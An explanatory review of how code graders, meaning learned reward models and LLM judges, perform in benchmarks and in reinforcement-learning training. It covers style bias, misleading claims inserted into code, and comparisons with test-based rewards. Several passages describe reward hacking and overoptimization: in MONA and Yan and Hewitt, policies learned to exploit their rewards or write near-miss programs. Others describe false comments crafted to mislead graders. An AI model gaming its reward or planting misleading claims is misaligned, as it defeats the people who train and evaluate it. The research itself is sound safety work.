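Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B both judged correctness with over 87% accuracy on the ordinary pairs but barely beat guessing on the altered ones. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the alterations, because the altered pairs involve different problems and Paul and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs before the changes. Athene-RM-70B's near-zero rank correlation suggests that it could hardly tell contest solutions apart even when they were unaltered. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked unaltered solutions fairly well, so the alterations probably explain more of its drop.

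A grader's skill at judging readability evidently doesn't determine how easily it is misled. Themis-RM-8B beat CodeScaler-8B by almost 13 points on readability, but the two did equally well on the altered pairs. Themis-RM-0.6B judged readability better than Athene-RM-70B but scored close to chance on the altered pairs. AceCodeRM-32B was by far the worst of the seven on readability, yet it was harder to mislead than either of those two.

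AceCodeRM-32B did comparatively well on altered C++ and Java solutions, but this may not reflect real robustness, because it ranked unaltered ones little better than chance. It may score programs lower for some of the features that the alterations added to broken code. It would then be correct to reject those programs, but only because of their appearance.

Themis-RM's training data may help explain the strong results of its larger versions. For about 55,000 pairs, a language model inserted bugs into working programs under instructions to preserve the code's surface structure and leave no hint of the bug in names or comments. The programs in such a pair are hard to tell apart by appearance. But Paul and colleagues don't report how Themis-RM does on altered pairs without this part of the training, and size clearly matters too, since the smallest version was trained on the same data.

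### The same answer in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (*RM-Bench*, 2024) measured the effect of style more directly, by giving the correct and the broken answer in several styles and comparing every combination. For code, they had GPT-4o write several answers to each problem from HumanEvalPack. They then picked one answer that passed the tests and one that failed, keeping only the 228 problems that had both. Because the same model wrote both answers, a grader can't succeed by preferring the stronger model's way of writing.

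GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each one as detailed plain text, and then summarise the plain text as a concise answer. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the broken one give nine comparisons per problem. Let $A_{ij}$ be the reward model's accuracy when the correct answer has style $i$ and the broken one has style $j$, where 1 is concise, 2 is detailed, and 3 is detailed with Markdown. The benchmark's three scores are

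$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The correct answer is written in the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the broken answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing every time.

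Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall average in the paper, was only 30.7% accurate on the hard code comparisons, where the broken answer is the more elaborate one. It scored the broken answer higher more than two times out of three. Its average across the easy, normal and hard code comparisons was 54.5%, so its easy and normal scores must average about 66%. If its normal score lies between the other two, as it does on mathematics and chat, its easy score is at least 66%. In that case, its accuracy was at least 35 points higher when the correct answer was the more elaborate one.

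People often quote a different hard score for this model, 46.6%, which averages chat, mathematics, code and safety. That average understates the effect because it includes safety, where the model's hard score must have been about 93%. Its hard scores for chat and mathematics were 34% and 28%, close to its score for code.

The difference in style between code answers was also fairly small. In chat, the Markdown version of a correct answer was about ten times as long as the concise one. In code, it was only about a third longer, because the program made up much of the answer.

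### Style that carries a false claim

The three versions don't always differ in style alone. One problem calls for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. GPT-4o's broken answer was

```python
def closest_integer(value):
    number = float(value)
    rounded_number = round(number)
    return int(rounded_number)
```

Python's `round` rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the function wrongly returns 14 for 14.5, although it handles 15.5 correctly. The concise version of this answer describes the steps and gives the code. Both detailed versions falsely add that Python rounds halves away from zero, as required. If a reward model preferred a detailed version of this broken answer, either the extra length or the false claim could have been the reason, but the hard score counts both as style bias.

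A reward model can also have a high hard score and still be influenced by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had one of the best overall hard scores, 69%, but scored only 57% on the easy comparisons. It evidently rated concise answers higher, which helped when the broken answer was more elaborate. Liu and colleagues also found a reward model that rated code higher when it had no explanation, which their three styles don't measure. The gap between the easy and hard scores is a better measure of style bias than the hard score alone, and the average better shows whether the model recognises correct code.

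By that measure, all the reward models of 2024 did poorly, averaging between 49% and 59% on code. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored highest. It outputs separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which should let it recognise that an answer is long without rating it more correct. Its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones in safety. In code and mathematics, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a separate score for length didn't enable the model to find the errors. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that CodeScaler beat existing reward models by 3.3 points on the benchmark's code section.

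### Inserted bugs and a model's own mistakes

RM-Bench and Themis-CodeRewardBench both draw on HumanEvalPack, but the broken programs have different origins. Themis-CodeRewardBench uses the bugs that people inserted into working solutions, whereas RM-Bench uses GPT-4o's own failed attempts. Seven reward models appear in both papers:

| Reward model | Inserted bugs | GPT-4o's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
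| internlm2-20b-reward | 97.9% | 56.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 97.5% | 54.8% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 97.0% | 57.8% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 95.9% | 54.1% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 90.0% | 56.9% |

The right-hand column exaggerates the difference because it includes comparisons between answers in different styles. If those comparisons averaged 50%, as they would for a model that followed style alone, the seven models' accuracy on answers in matching styles would be between 49% and 73%, still far below their scores on inserted bugs.

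This supports the earlier guess that graders catch an isolated error in familiar code more easily than they catch a model's own failed attempt, though the evidence covers reward models, not LLM judges. Training data could also explain the result. HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, so a reward model may have been trained on them and give lower scores to any code that departs from them. GPT-4o's correct answers are less likely to match a solution in the reward model's training data.

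Given this comparison, the 87% and 88% correctness scores on Themis-CodeRewardBench are also weak evidence of how accurately a grader will judge a policy's code during training, because the benchmark's bugs were inserted and a policy makes its own mistakes.

### How often the hard comparisons arise

In practice, a grader may seldom have to choose between answers in such different styles. Liu and colleagues note that language models tend to format their code answers consistently. When they compared reward models with the policies trained on them, they therefore used the normal score for code and the hard score for mathematics and safety. Across the three areas, benchmark scores correlated with policy performance at 0.55. They had only four reward models, though, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

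Consistent formatting reduces the effect of style but doesn't remove it. If a policy adds a longer explanation to one answer in twenty, a reward model biased like Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B will tend to score that answer higher, and training will make long explanations more common. Developers can prevent this by removing the explanation before scoring. Zhu and colleagues pass CodeScaler only the program, taken from a single code block, but this still includes any comments in the code.

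## Training the same model on learned rewards and on test results

Accuracy benchmarks measure how well a grader judges existing programs. To measure how a grader affects training, researchers train copies of one policy on the same problems with different rewards, then test each copy on new problems. If a learned reward model mostly rewards code for looking plausible, the policy trained on it should solve fewer of those new problems than the policy trained on test results.

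Policies trained with several learned reward models did worse than policies trained on test results, and in two projects a training run collapsed. But one learned reward model produced a policy that was better at programming than the one trained on test results.

### An early comparison with machine-written tests

For *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) needed tests for far more problems than programming contests supply. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 programming questions and generate around 20 tests for each. Many of the tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one solution per question and deleted every test that this solution failed. After dropping questions with fewer than five remaining tests, they had 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests.

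This filter relies on the stronger model's solution being correct. If that solution failed to merge touching intervals, the filter would delete a correct test for that case and keep an incorrect one.

Zeng and colleagues used the tests to train AceCodeRM, the learned reward model that did poorly on *CodeJudgeBench*. The model that they were turning into a grader wrote 16 programs per question, and they formed pairs from these. The preferred program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points, and the other had to pass at least one test. The result was about 300,000 pairs. (*CodeJudgeBench* describes the training set as about 89,000 pairs from GPT-4o, but that number matches only one of its three parts.)

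Under this rule, a preferred program can still be broken. The rule also excludes every pair of a correct program and a nearly correct one, because the rejected program must pass less than 60% of the tests. AceCodeRM's training data therefore contained no pair that differed only by a bug as small as the one in the merging function.

Zeng and colleagues then trained each of three policies twice, once with AceCodeRM's scores and once with a pass/fail reward from the tests. The average gains were small for policies that already followed instructions, at 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Zhu and colleagues, who built CodeScaler a year later, cite this work as evidence that it was hard to match test-based rewards with learned ones. They also say that training on learned rewards was often unstable and often led to reward hacking, where a policy raises its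 reward without getting better at the task.

### Four rewards on contest problems

Zhu and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, on DeepCoder, the collection of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. They used GRPO for 250 steps, sampling eight programs per problem. Each trained policy then generated eight programs for every problem in four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP, and a sample from the contest site Codeforces. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests, averaged over the four benchmarks.

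| Reward during training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests, pass or fail | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Every reward improved both policies. Even the Skywork model, which was barely more accurate than guessing on programs altered to mislead it, helped the 8B policy solve more problems, though the gain was only about a third of the gain from tests. CodeScaler was the only learned reward model to outperform tests, by 1.55 points with the smaller policy and 4.23 with the larger one.

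The averages don't show the large differences between easy and hard problems. Training the 14B policy with AceCodeRM gave 81.2% on MBPP's short exercises, compared with 75.5% for training with tests. On Codeforces, AceCodeRM's 13.4% was below the 20.8% for tests. A grader can apparently work well for training a model to write simple functions but poorly for contest algorithms. CodeScaler's lead with the 14B policy was 6.2 points on MBPP and 4.1 on Codeforces.

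Each cell in the table comes from one trained policy, so a lead of 1.55 points could be luck. The direction of the result is better supported, because Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two collections of synthetic problems, KodCode and rStarCoder, and CodeScaler's average was higher in all six comparisons.

### Tests supplied the labels

CodeScaler scores a program without running it, but the correctness labels it learned from came from running tests. Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 24,000 problems with an ordinary test-based reward and saved the programs it wrote. They discarded those from the first 100 steps and paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They then retrained the Skywork reward model on the resulting 52,574 pairs to produce CodeScaler. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same problems,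 with CodeScaler's scores as the reward.

Training therefore still relied on executing code, but at an earlier stage. This affects the comparison with tests, partly because CodeScaler had already been trained on passing and failing programs for many of the training problems, written by an earlier copy of the 8B policy.

Second, the policy trained on CodeScaler had two rounds of training, while the policy trained directly on tests had one round of the same length. Based on the batch size Zhu and colleagues give, the first of the two rounds ran about 256,000 programs against tests. A fairer comparison would use a policy trained on tests for twice as long, but the published comparisons don't include one.

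The quality of those earlier tests also matters. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model in the same way, but took its labels from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rStarCoder problems with each reward model. Next to the result for rStarCoder's own tests, the scores were:

| Reward on rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
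|---|---|---|---|
| The problems' own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model with KodCode labels | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| CodeScaler (DeepCoder labels) | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

When the reward model was trained on labels from weaker tests, it gave worse results than direct testing on two of the three benchmarks. CodeScaler did better than direct testing on all three, so its advantage on synthetic problems seems to come from existing verified tests for other problems. A developer who has no reliable tests may not get the same result.

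### Keeping invalid code from earning reward

In test-based training, a program with a syntax error fails when the system tries to run it. A reward model doesn't run the code, so it may give a high score to code that doesn't parse. Zhu and colleagues therefore check each response before CodeScaler scores it. The reward is zero unless the response contains exactly one code block and the code parses into a syntax tree.

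Zero is not automatically a penalty, though. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed lower limit, so a valid program with a score of −3 would earn less than a response with no usable code. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues transform the score $r$ of every valid program:

$$R = \ln(1 + e^{r})$$

A score of −3 becomes 0.05, a score of 0 becomes 0.69, and a score of 10 barely changes. The order of the programs stays the same, but every valid program now gets a higher reward than an invalid one. Early in training, the share of invalid responses rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250, it had dropped to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy.

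A policy could also learn one impressive program and submit it for every problem. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected program was a solution to a different problem. These pairs made up about 30% of the data. On a test set that included such mismatched programs, CodeScaler's AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990. The researchers also kept a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which they found made training with a reward model more stable.

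Another run tested how much the safeguards contributed. It trained the 8B policy on the original Skywork model's scores again, but with the syntax checks and the transformed score. The average over the four benchmarks rose from 29.33 to about 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler, which is the Skywork model with extra training, raised it to 38.56. Both of these runs had the same safeguards, so the new training pairs account for about 6.6 of the 9.2 points between the original Skywork run and the CodeScaler run.

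The evidence for strict labels is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained a variant of CodeScaler that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests. The policy trained on this variant averaged 37.94, compared with 38.56 for strict labels, and they attribute the loss to bugs in the programs counted as good. But the loss comes entirely from MBPP, where the variant scored 4.8 points lower. It scored 1.1 points higher than strict labels on CodeContests and 1.8 points higher on Codeforces. For hard problems, where few programs pass every test, a nearly correct program may still be a useful example.

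### Broken programs that CodeScaler preferred

CodeScaler still makes mistakes that would reward plausible but broken code. Zhu and colleagues checked its scores against test results for programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during training. In pairs of one correct and one broken program, CodeScaler scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. However, in about one in five groups of eight programs, the top-scoring program was broken.

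In one case, the program is given a row of black and white balls and must count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. The correct solution reads the row from left to right and, for every white ball, adds the number of black balls it has already passed. It is 278 characters long and has no comments. The broken solution does the same from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. For a row that is already in order, such as white, white, black, it returns 2 instead of 0. It is 661 characters long and explains almost every step in a comment.

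CodeScaler gave the correct program 4.0 and the broken one 7.5, well above its average of 3.8 for broken programs. Its average for correct programs was 10.9. The case closely resembles the two merging functions from the start, where the broken version is also better documented.

Zhu and colleagues found 347 groups in which a broken program had the top score. These programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly relies on length and keywords. Problem difficulty could also produce this pattern, because harder problems need longer programs and are harder to grade. The reasoning the policy wrote before these programs was also 38% longer than usual. CodeScaler sees only the code, so this reasoning can't have affected its scores directly, which makes difficulty a serious alternative explanation.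 Comparing long and short programs for the same problem would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### Rising scores and falling correctness

If CodeScaler rewards length even slightly, longer training could in principle turn that preference into overoptimization. Diagnosing this requires seeing the learned score rise while the share of correct programs stalls or falls, because a low final result can have other causes. If both measures fall, training has become unstable, and the policy isn't exploiting the grader. The grader is just giving a weak training signal if both rise more slowly than they might.

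Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest plot of how the learned score and the share of correct programs change during training. They extended the 8B run with CodeScaler from 250 steps to 650 and measured the policy every 50 steps. Both measures rose throughout. The average score climbed from 1.73 to 8.82 in the first 200 steps alone, so the policy had plenty of opportunity to find ways to raise it without producing more correct programs.

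They take this as confirmation that reward hacking did not occur. The plot shows that correctness did not fall within 650 steps on problems CodeScaler had been trained on. But CodeScaler's rewards could still have limited how much the policy improved. Checking this would require the curve for a policy trained on test results for 650 steps.

Their training runs with the other graders went less smoothly on a larger problem set. They had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, without tests, and added them to the 24,000 existing ones. The 8B policy trained on CodeScaler's scores averaged 39.60, which is 14.64 points above the starting model. Training on the original problems alone had already produced 13.60 of those points.

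Training on the 44,000 problems collapsed when the Skywork model supplied the reward. The policy's responses kept getting longer, and the scores dropped rapidly. Its best average before the collapse was 30.98. Because the learned score fell too, the collapse itself was instability rather than overoptimization. The responses could have started growing because the Skywork model at first gave longer ones higher scores, but Zhu and colleagues describe only the collapse.

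Training with AceCodeRM is a more likely case of overoptimization. It didn't collapse, but the policy got steadily worse, ending with a reported average of 32.43. If AceCodeRM's scores rose as the policy got worse, this was overoptimization, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they did.

Best-of-N selection gives another view of AceCodeRM, because the highest score in a sample can only rise, on average, as the sample grows. Zeng and colleagues report results for 16, 32 and 64 programs per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

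| Programs per problem | HumanEval | MBPP | MBPP with extra tests | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.4% | 76.5% | 64.3% | 47.7% |
| 32 | 79.9% | 76.2% | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| 64 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 61.9% | 49.3% |

On both versions of MBPP, higher scores went with fewer correct choices. This fits the definition of overoptimization, and it also happened with programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. But the declines are small enough to be chance, and the average over all benchmarks kept rising.

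Policies can learn to write near-miss programs if the reward favours them. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded three models only for programs that passed some of their tests but not all. After training, 59% to 67% of the programs fell into this category, compared with 11% to 15% for models rewarded for passing every test. Yan and Hewitt computed the reward by running the code, so their result shows how a policy responds to such a reward, but not that any code grader gives one.

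Models can also exploit test-based rewards. In *MONA* (2025), a policy wrote tests and then code, and its main reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit this reward.

All the code graders in these training runs are learned reward models. An LLM judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" gives a much coarser reward, so a policy trained on it could go wrong in other ways or at a different speed.

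### Best-of-N results don't predict training results

The second collapse happened in work on coding agents. It involved one of the two graders that Shum and colleagues had found almost equally good at best-of-N selection.

Both graders learned from 20,000 attempts at fixing issues in software projects. The grader that supported steady training learned from two successful attempts for every failed one, made by several models on tasks from several collections. The grader that led to the collapse learned from four failures for every success, all made by a model other than the policy on tasks from one collection. Any of these three differences could have caused the collapse. In a sample of eight tasks, the grader behind the collapse often gave successful attempts low scores and failed attempts high ones, and Shum and colleagues blame the collapse on this overlap. They describe the collapse as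 instability and do not claim that the grader's scores kept rising as results got worse.

CodeScaler's smaller versions independently support judging a reward model separately on choosing between programs and on training. The version with 1.7 billion parameters was worse than the Skywork model at choosing the best of eight programs, averaging 38.2% to Skywork's 41.2%, but it was clearly better as a training reward. The 8B policy reached 35.40 when trained with the small CodeScaler and about 32.0 with Skywork, even when Skywork had the same safeguards.

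A likely reason is that the small CodeScaler was trained on the same problems as the policy, while the best-of-eight test used other problems. If so, knowledge of the training problems matters more for reinforcement learning than a general ability to pick the best program. A best-of-N test on new problems would not measure that knowledge.

### Adding a learned score to the test result

Shum and colleagues didn't rely on the grader alone. They trained a final version, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts, again labelled by tests, and combined its score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

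$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the attempt passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes earns between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails earns between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one, however wrong the grader is. At worst, the grader gives the failure 1 and the success 0, and both earn a total of 1. If the grader's score were the only reward, the failure would earn one point more than the success.

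Shum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 16 attempts per task and no drift penalty. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on both SWE-RM's scores and test results solved 54.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on test results alone. The policy trained only on SWE-RM's scores improved faster at first but finished weaker. They attribute the fast start to the continuous scores and the weak finish to errors that no test corrected.

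The difference of three points amounts to 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which one pair of runs can't establish firmly. But the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM's score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
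| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated grader's score only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On these four, training on SWE-RM's score alone worked about as well as training on test results alone. This matters for real software projects, where running the tests takes a lot of resources.

The last row is for a third grader, which Shum and colleagues trained on only 5,000 attempts. They describe it as about as good as SWE-RM at best-of-N selection, but it had a lower AUC and worse calibration. The policy trained with it solved roughly half as many tasks as the other policies. Without the starting model's scores on these benchmarks, we can't tell whether training with this grader made the policy worse or only failed to improve it. The comparison also can't show that poor calibration caused the weaker result, because the grader was worse in other ways too.

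The combined reward can still encourage plausible but broken work in one case, when all 16 attempts at a task fail. The tests then give every attempt the same reward, so the grader's scores alone determine which ones training encourages. Rescaling within the group magnifies small differences between those scores. For example, if four failed attempts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the last one gets a value of 1.73 after rescaling. One successful attempt among three failures would get the same value under a pass/fail reward.

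On the hardest tasks, the policy can learn as much from a slightly better-looking failure as it would from a success. This helps if that failure is closer to a fix, but does harm if it only has more confident commentary, which SWE-RM is given along with the patch. The good results suggest that SWE-RM's rankings were mostly sound, but Shum and colleagues didn't train a policy with the commentary hidden from SWE-RM, so the commentary's effect is unknown.

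Masud and colleagues describe another way to combine the two rewards that avoids this problem. Posterior-GRPO adds a learned score for the quality of the policy's reasoning only if the program passes its tests, so a failed program gets nothing from the learned score, however good it looks. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional reward for short programs. The drawback is that the learned score no longer helps on tasks where every attempt fails, which is where Shum and colleagues hoped it would help most.

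### Whether learned rewards win only where tests are weak

A sceptic can accept these findings and still argue that learned rewards win only when the tests are noisy and give wrong results, or sparse and rarely distinguish one attempt from another. Better tests would then remove the advantage.

The results from software projects are compatible with this view. Shum and colleagues say that many of their training tasks had unchecked tests and that a pass/fail reward gave too little guidance. Training on verified tests worked better than training on rewards from AceCodeRM or Skywork.

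CodeScaler's results fit less well. If it won by avoiding noise, its lead should be larger on synthetic problems, whose tests are less reliable. Its lead in points was:

| Training problems | Tests | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | Verified | +1.55 | +4.23 |
| KodCode | Machine-written | +1.72 | +1.71 |
| rStarCoder | Machine-written | +0.64 | +2.18 |

CodeScaler's largest lead over test-based rewards came on the problems with the best tests. CodeScaler had also learned from these problems, and that familiarity may have outweighed any effect of noise. Still, the 14B result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that a learned reward can't beat good tests.

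Sparse rewards are harder to rule out, because good tests don't prevent them. With GRPO, a group teaches the policy nothing if all its programs get the same reward. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, a pass/fail reward makes this happen in a group of eight with probability

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The chance that a problem goes unused in training is less than 1% when the policy solves it half the time. It rises to 66% when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and to 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, so even perfect tests leave many hard and easy problems unused. A learned reward model gives every program a different score, so it always provides a direction for updating the policy. Zhu and colleagues credit this for CodeScaler's gains.

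*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed did not reliably improve on a pass/fail reward across several policies and algorithms, which suggests that more varied rewards aren't enough on their own. The pass rate did vary more within a group, but the resulting updates didn't consistently make fully correct programs more likely. According to the paper, the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, and the updates from two partly correct programs can cancel out.

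The merging task illustrates the first reason. A function that sorts the intervals and returns them unmerged passes every test in which no intervals overlap or touch. Its pass rate could be high, but it is no closer to correct merging than a program that merges overlapping intervals but crashes on an empty list.

So varied scores alone can't explain CodeScaler's success. Its scores must also have carried some information about which failed programs, or which correct ones, were worth imitating.

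In extreme cases, however, almost any varied reward can beat tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in masked parts over several rounds. On hard problems, almost none of the programs passed their tests, so the test-based reward stayed near zero. One alternative was the score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style without running it. Pylint doesn't know what the program is supposed to do. The results for one of the two models, DiffuCoder, were:

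| Reward during training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Code can be extracted from the response | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Code parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |

The Pylint reward beat tests by 13 points on HumanEval, where a task counted as solved only if three separate programs all passed. Rewarding any response from which a script could extract code gained 11 points. Neither reward measures correctness, so beating a near-zero test reward doesn't show that a learned reward model measures correctness. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the Pylint reward gained only 0.6 points. With the other model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward gained little on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and did no better than tests on MBPP.

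In CodeScaler, by contrast, tests were an effective reward for the same policies, raising the 8B policy from 24.96 to 37.01. The sceptic's reply explains the diffusion results well and may explain part of the gain in software projects, but it doesn't explain away CodeScaler's results.

The sparse-reward explanation now depends on the groups that a pass/fail reward wastes, those in which every program passes or every program fails. A developer can recover some of that loss without a learned reward by sampling more programs for a problem until at least one passes and one fails. If a policy trained this way, with as many test runs as CodeScaler's two rounds used in total, still performed worse than the one trained on CodeScaler's scores, sparse rewards would no longer be enough to explain the difference.

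## Attempts to make graders notice the bug

To stop graders from overlooking bugs like the one in the merging function, researchers have trained them to reason for longer or to point out faults, which might help them see that the comparison leaves out touching intervals. Researchers have also given graders evidence from running the code. A single run on [1,2] and [2,3] would reveal the bug even if the grader hadn't noticed the faulty comparison.

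### Training graders to reason

Reasoning models led the judges on *CodeJudgeBench*, but they also differed from the others in size and training data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by training graders of three sizes with and without it. Each grader reads a list of two to five programs for one contest problem, all by the same model, and picks the one that passes every test. Exactly one does. The four list lengths are equally common, so guessing succeeds this often:

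$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) = 32.1\%$$

The graders trained on 50,000 easy lists, in which every broken program failed at least half of its tests. The full training recipe had three parts:

- **Long reasoning:** the grader could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) before answering.
- **On-policy training:** it learned from answers that it wrote during training, where the alternative was a fixed collection of answers written beforehand.
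- **Negative examples:** it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of lists, all from problems the graders had not trained on.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
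| Without on-policy training | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Without negative examples | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Long reasoning added 9 points for the smallest grader and 26 for the largest. On-policy training added 23 points for the smallest and 7 for the largest, while negative examples added 12 or 13 at every size. The smallest grader fell below chance without on-policy training because only 43% of its answers contained a readable verdict.

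The graders without long reasoning still wrote a short explanation of up to 4,096 tokens, and they started from a different version of the underlying model. When the reasoning graders had the same limit, they led by only 1 to 2 points at the two smaller sizes and 8 points at the largest. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting them reason at length. The largest reasoning grader's accuracy rose from 62.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 80.5% with 16,384.

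Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested 21 graders in use by having each choose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random would have solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing by running the tests would have solved 26.2%. The graders' choices solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best grader achieved 87% of the possible gain over random choice without running any code.

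### Near-miss programs and false claims

The average over the four sets hides large differences between them. The ordinary set resembles the training lists, and another contains programs by larger models than those that wrote the training programs. In the near-miss set, every broken program passes between 70% and 90% of its tests. The last set adds misleading claims to lists from the ordinary set.

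To choose these claims, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried twelve alterations on three reasoning models and measured how often a model that changed its answer switched to a broken program. Random switching would give about 50%. Compressing the correct program gave 51% and scrambling its names gave 56%, but labelling it incorrect gave 76%. They kept the six most misleading alterations. Three were added to the broken programs: a statement that the code is correct, a credit to an experienced developer, and a claim that the code is the contest site's reference solution. The other three were added to the correct program: a statement that it is incorrect, a credit to a junior developer, and comments describing a nonexistent error. The altered set therefore tests resistance to false claims, but not to long names or elaborate layout.

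For the 14-billion-parameter graders, the results were:

| Training | Ordinary lists | Larger authors | Near-miss programs | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| Without long reasoning | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Without on-policy training | 82.6% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Without negative examples | 75.6% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Long reasoning was the only part of the recipe that clearly helped with near-miss programs. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 points, while removing either of the other parts changed accuracy by less than two points. Even the best grader still chose a broken program in about a third of the near-miss lists. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, because the problems have only about 25 automatically generated tests each.

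The altered lists were made from the ordinary ones, so the drop between those two columns measures the effect of the claims. The full recipe lost 4 points, compared with 9 without long reasoning, 12 without on-policy training and 14 without negative examples. Reasoning did not always reduce the drop for smaller graders. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning grader lost 16 points, while the version without long reasoning lost 6.

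Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried including misleading claims in the training data of the smallest grader, attaching them at random so that they gave no hint about which program was correct. Accuracy on the altered lists changed by less than one percentage point for four of the five training recipes. With the full recipe it was 34.1%, below the 41.0% this grader reached with ordinary training and the longest reasoning limit. Larger graders may benefit more, since the larger versions of Themis-RM did well on pairs with misleading claims added after they were trained on bugs that left a program's appearance unchanged.

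### Critics that describe the bug

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt by OpenAI to train a model to explain bugs in words, which gives a developer something to check, instead of only picking a program. Human reviewers inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described the bugs, and OpenAI trained the critic on reviewers' ratings of its comments. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code.

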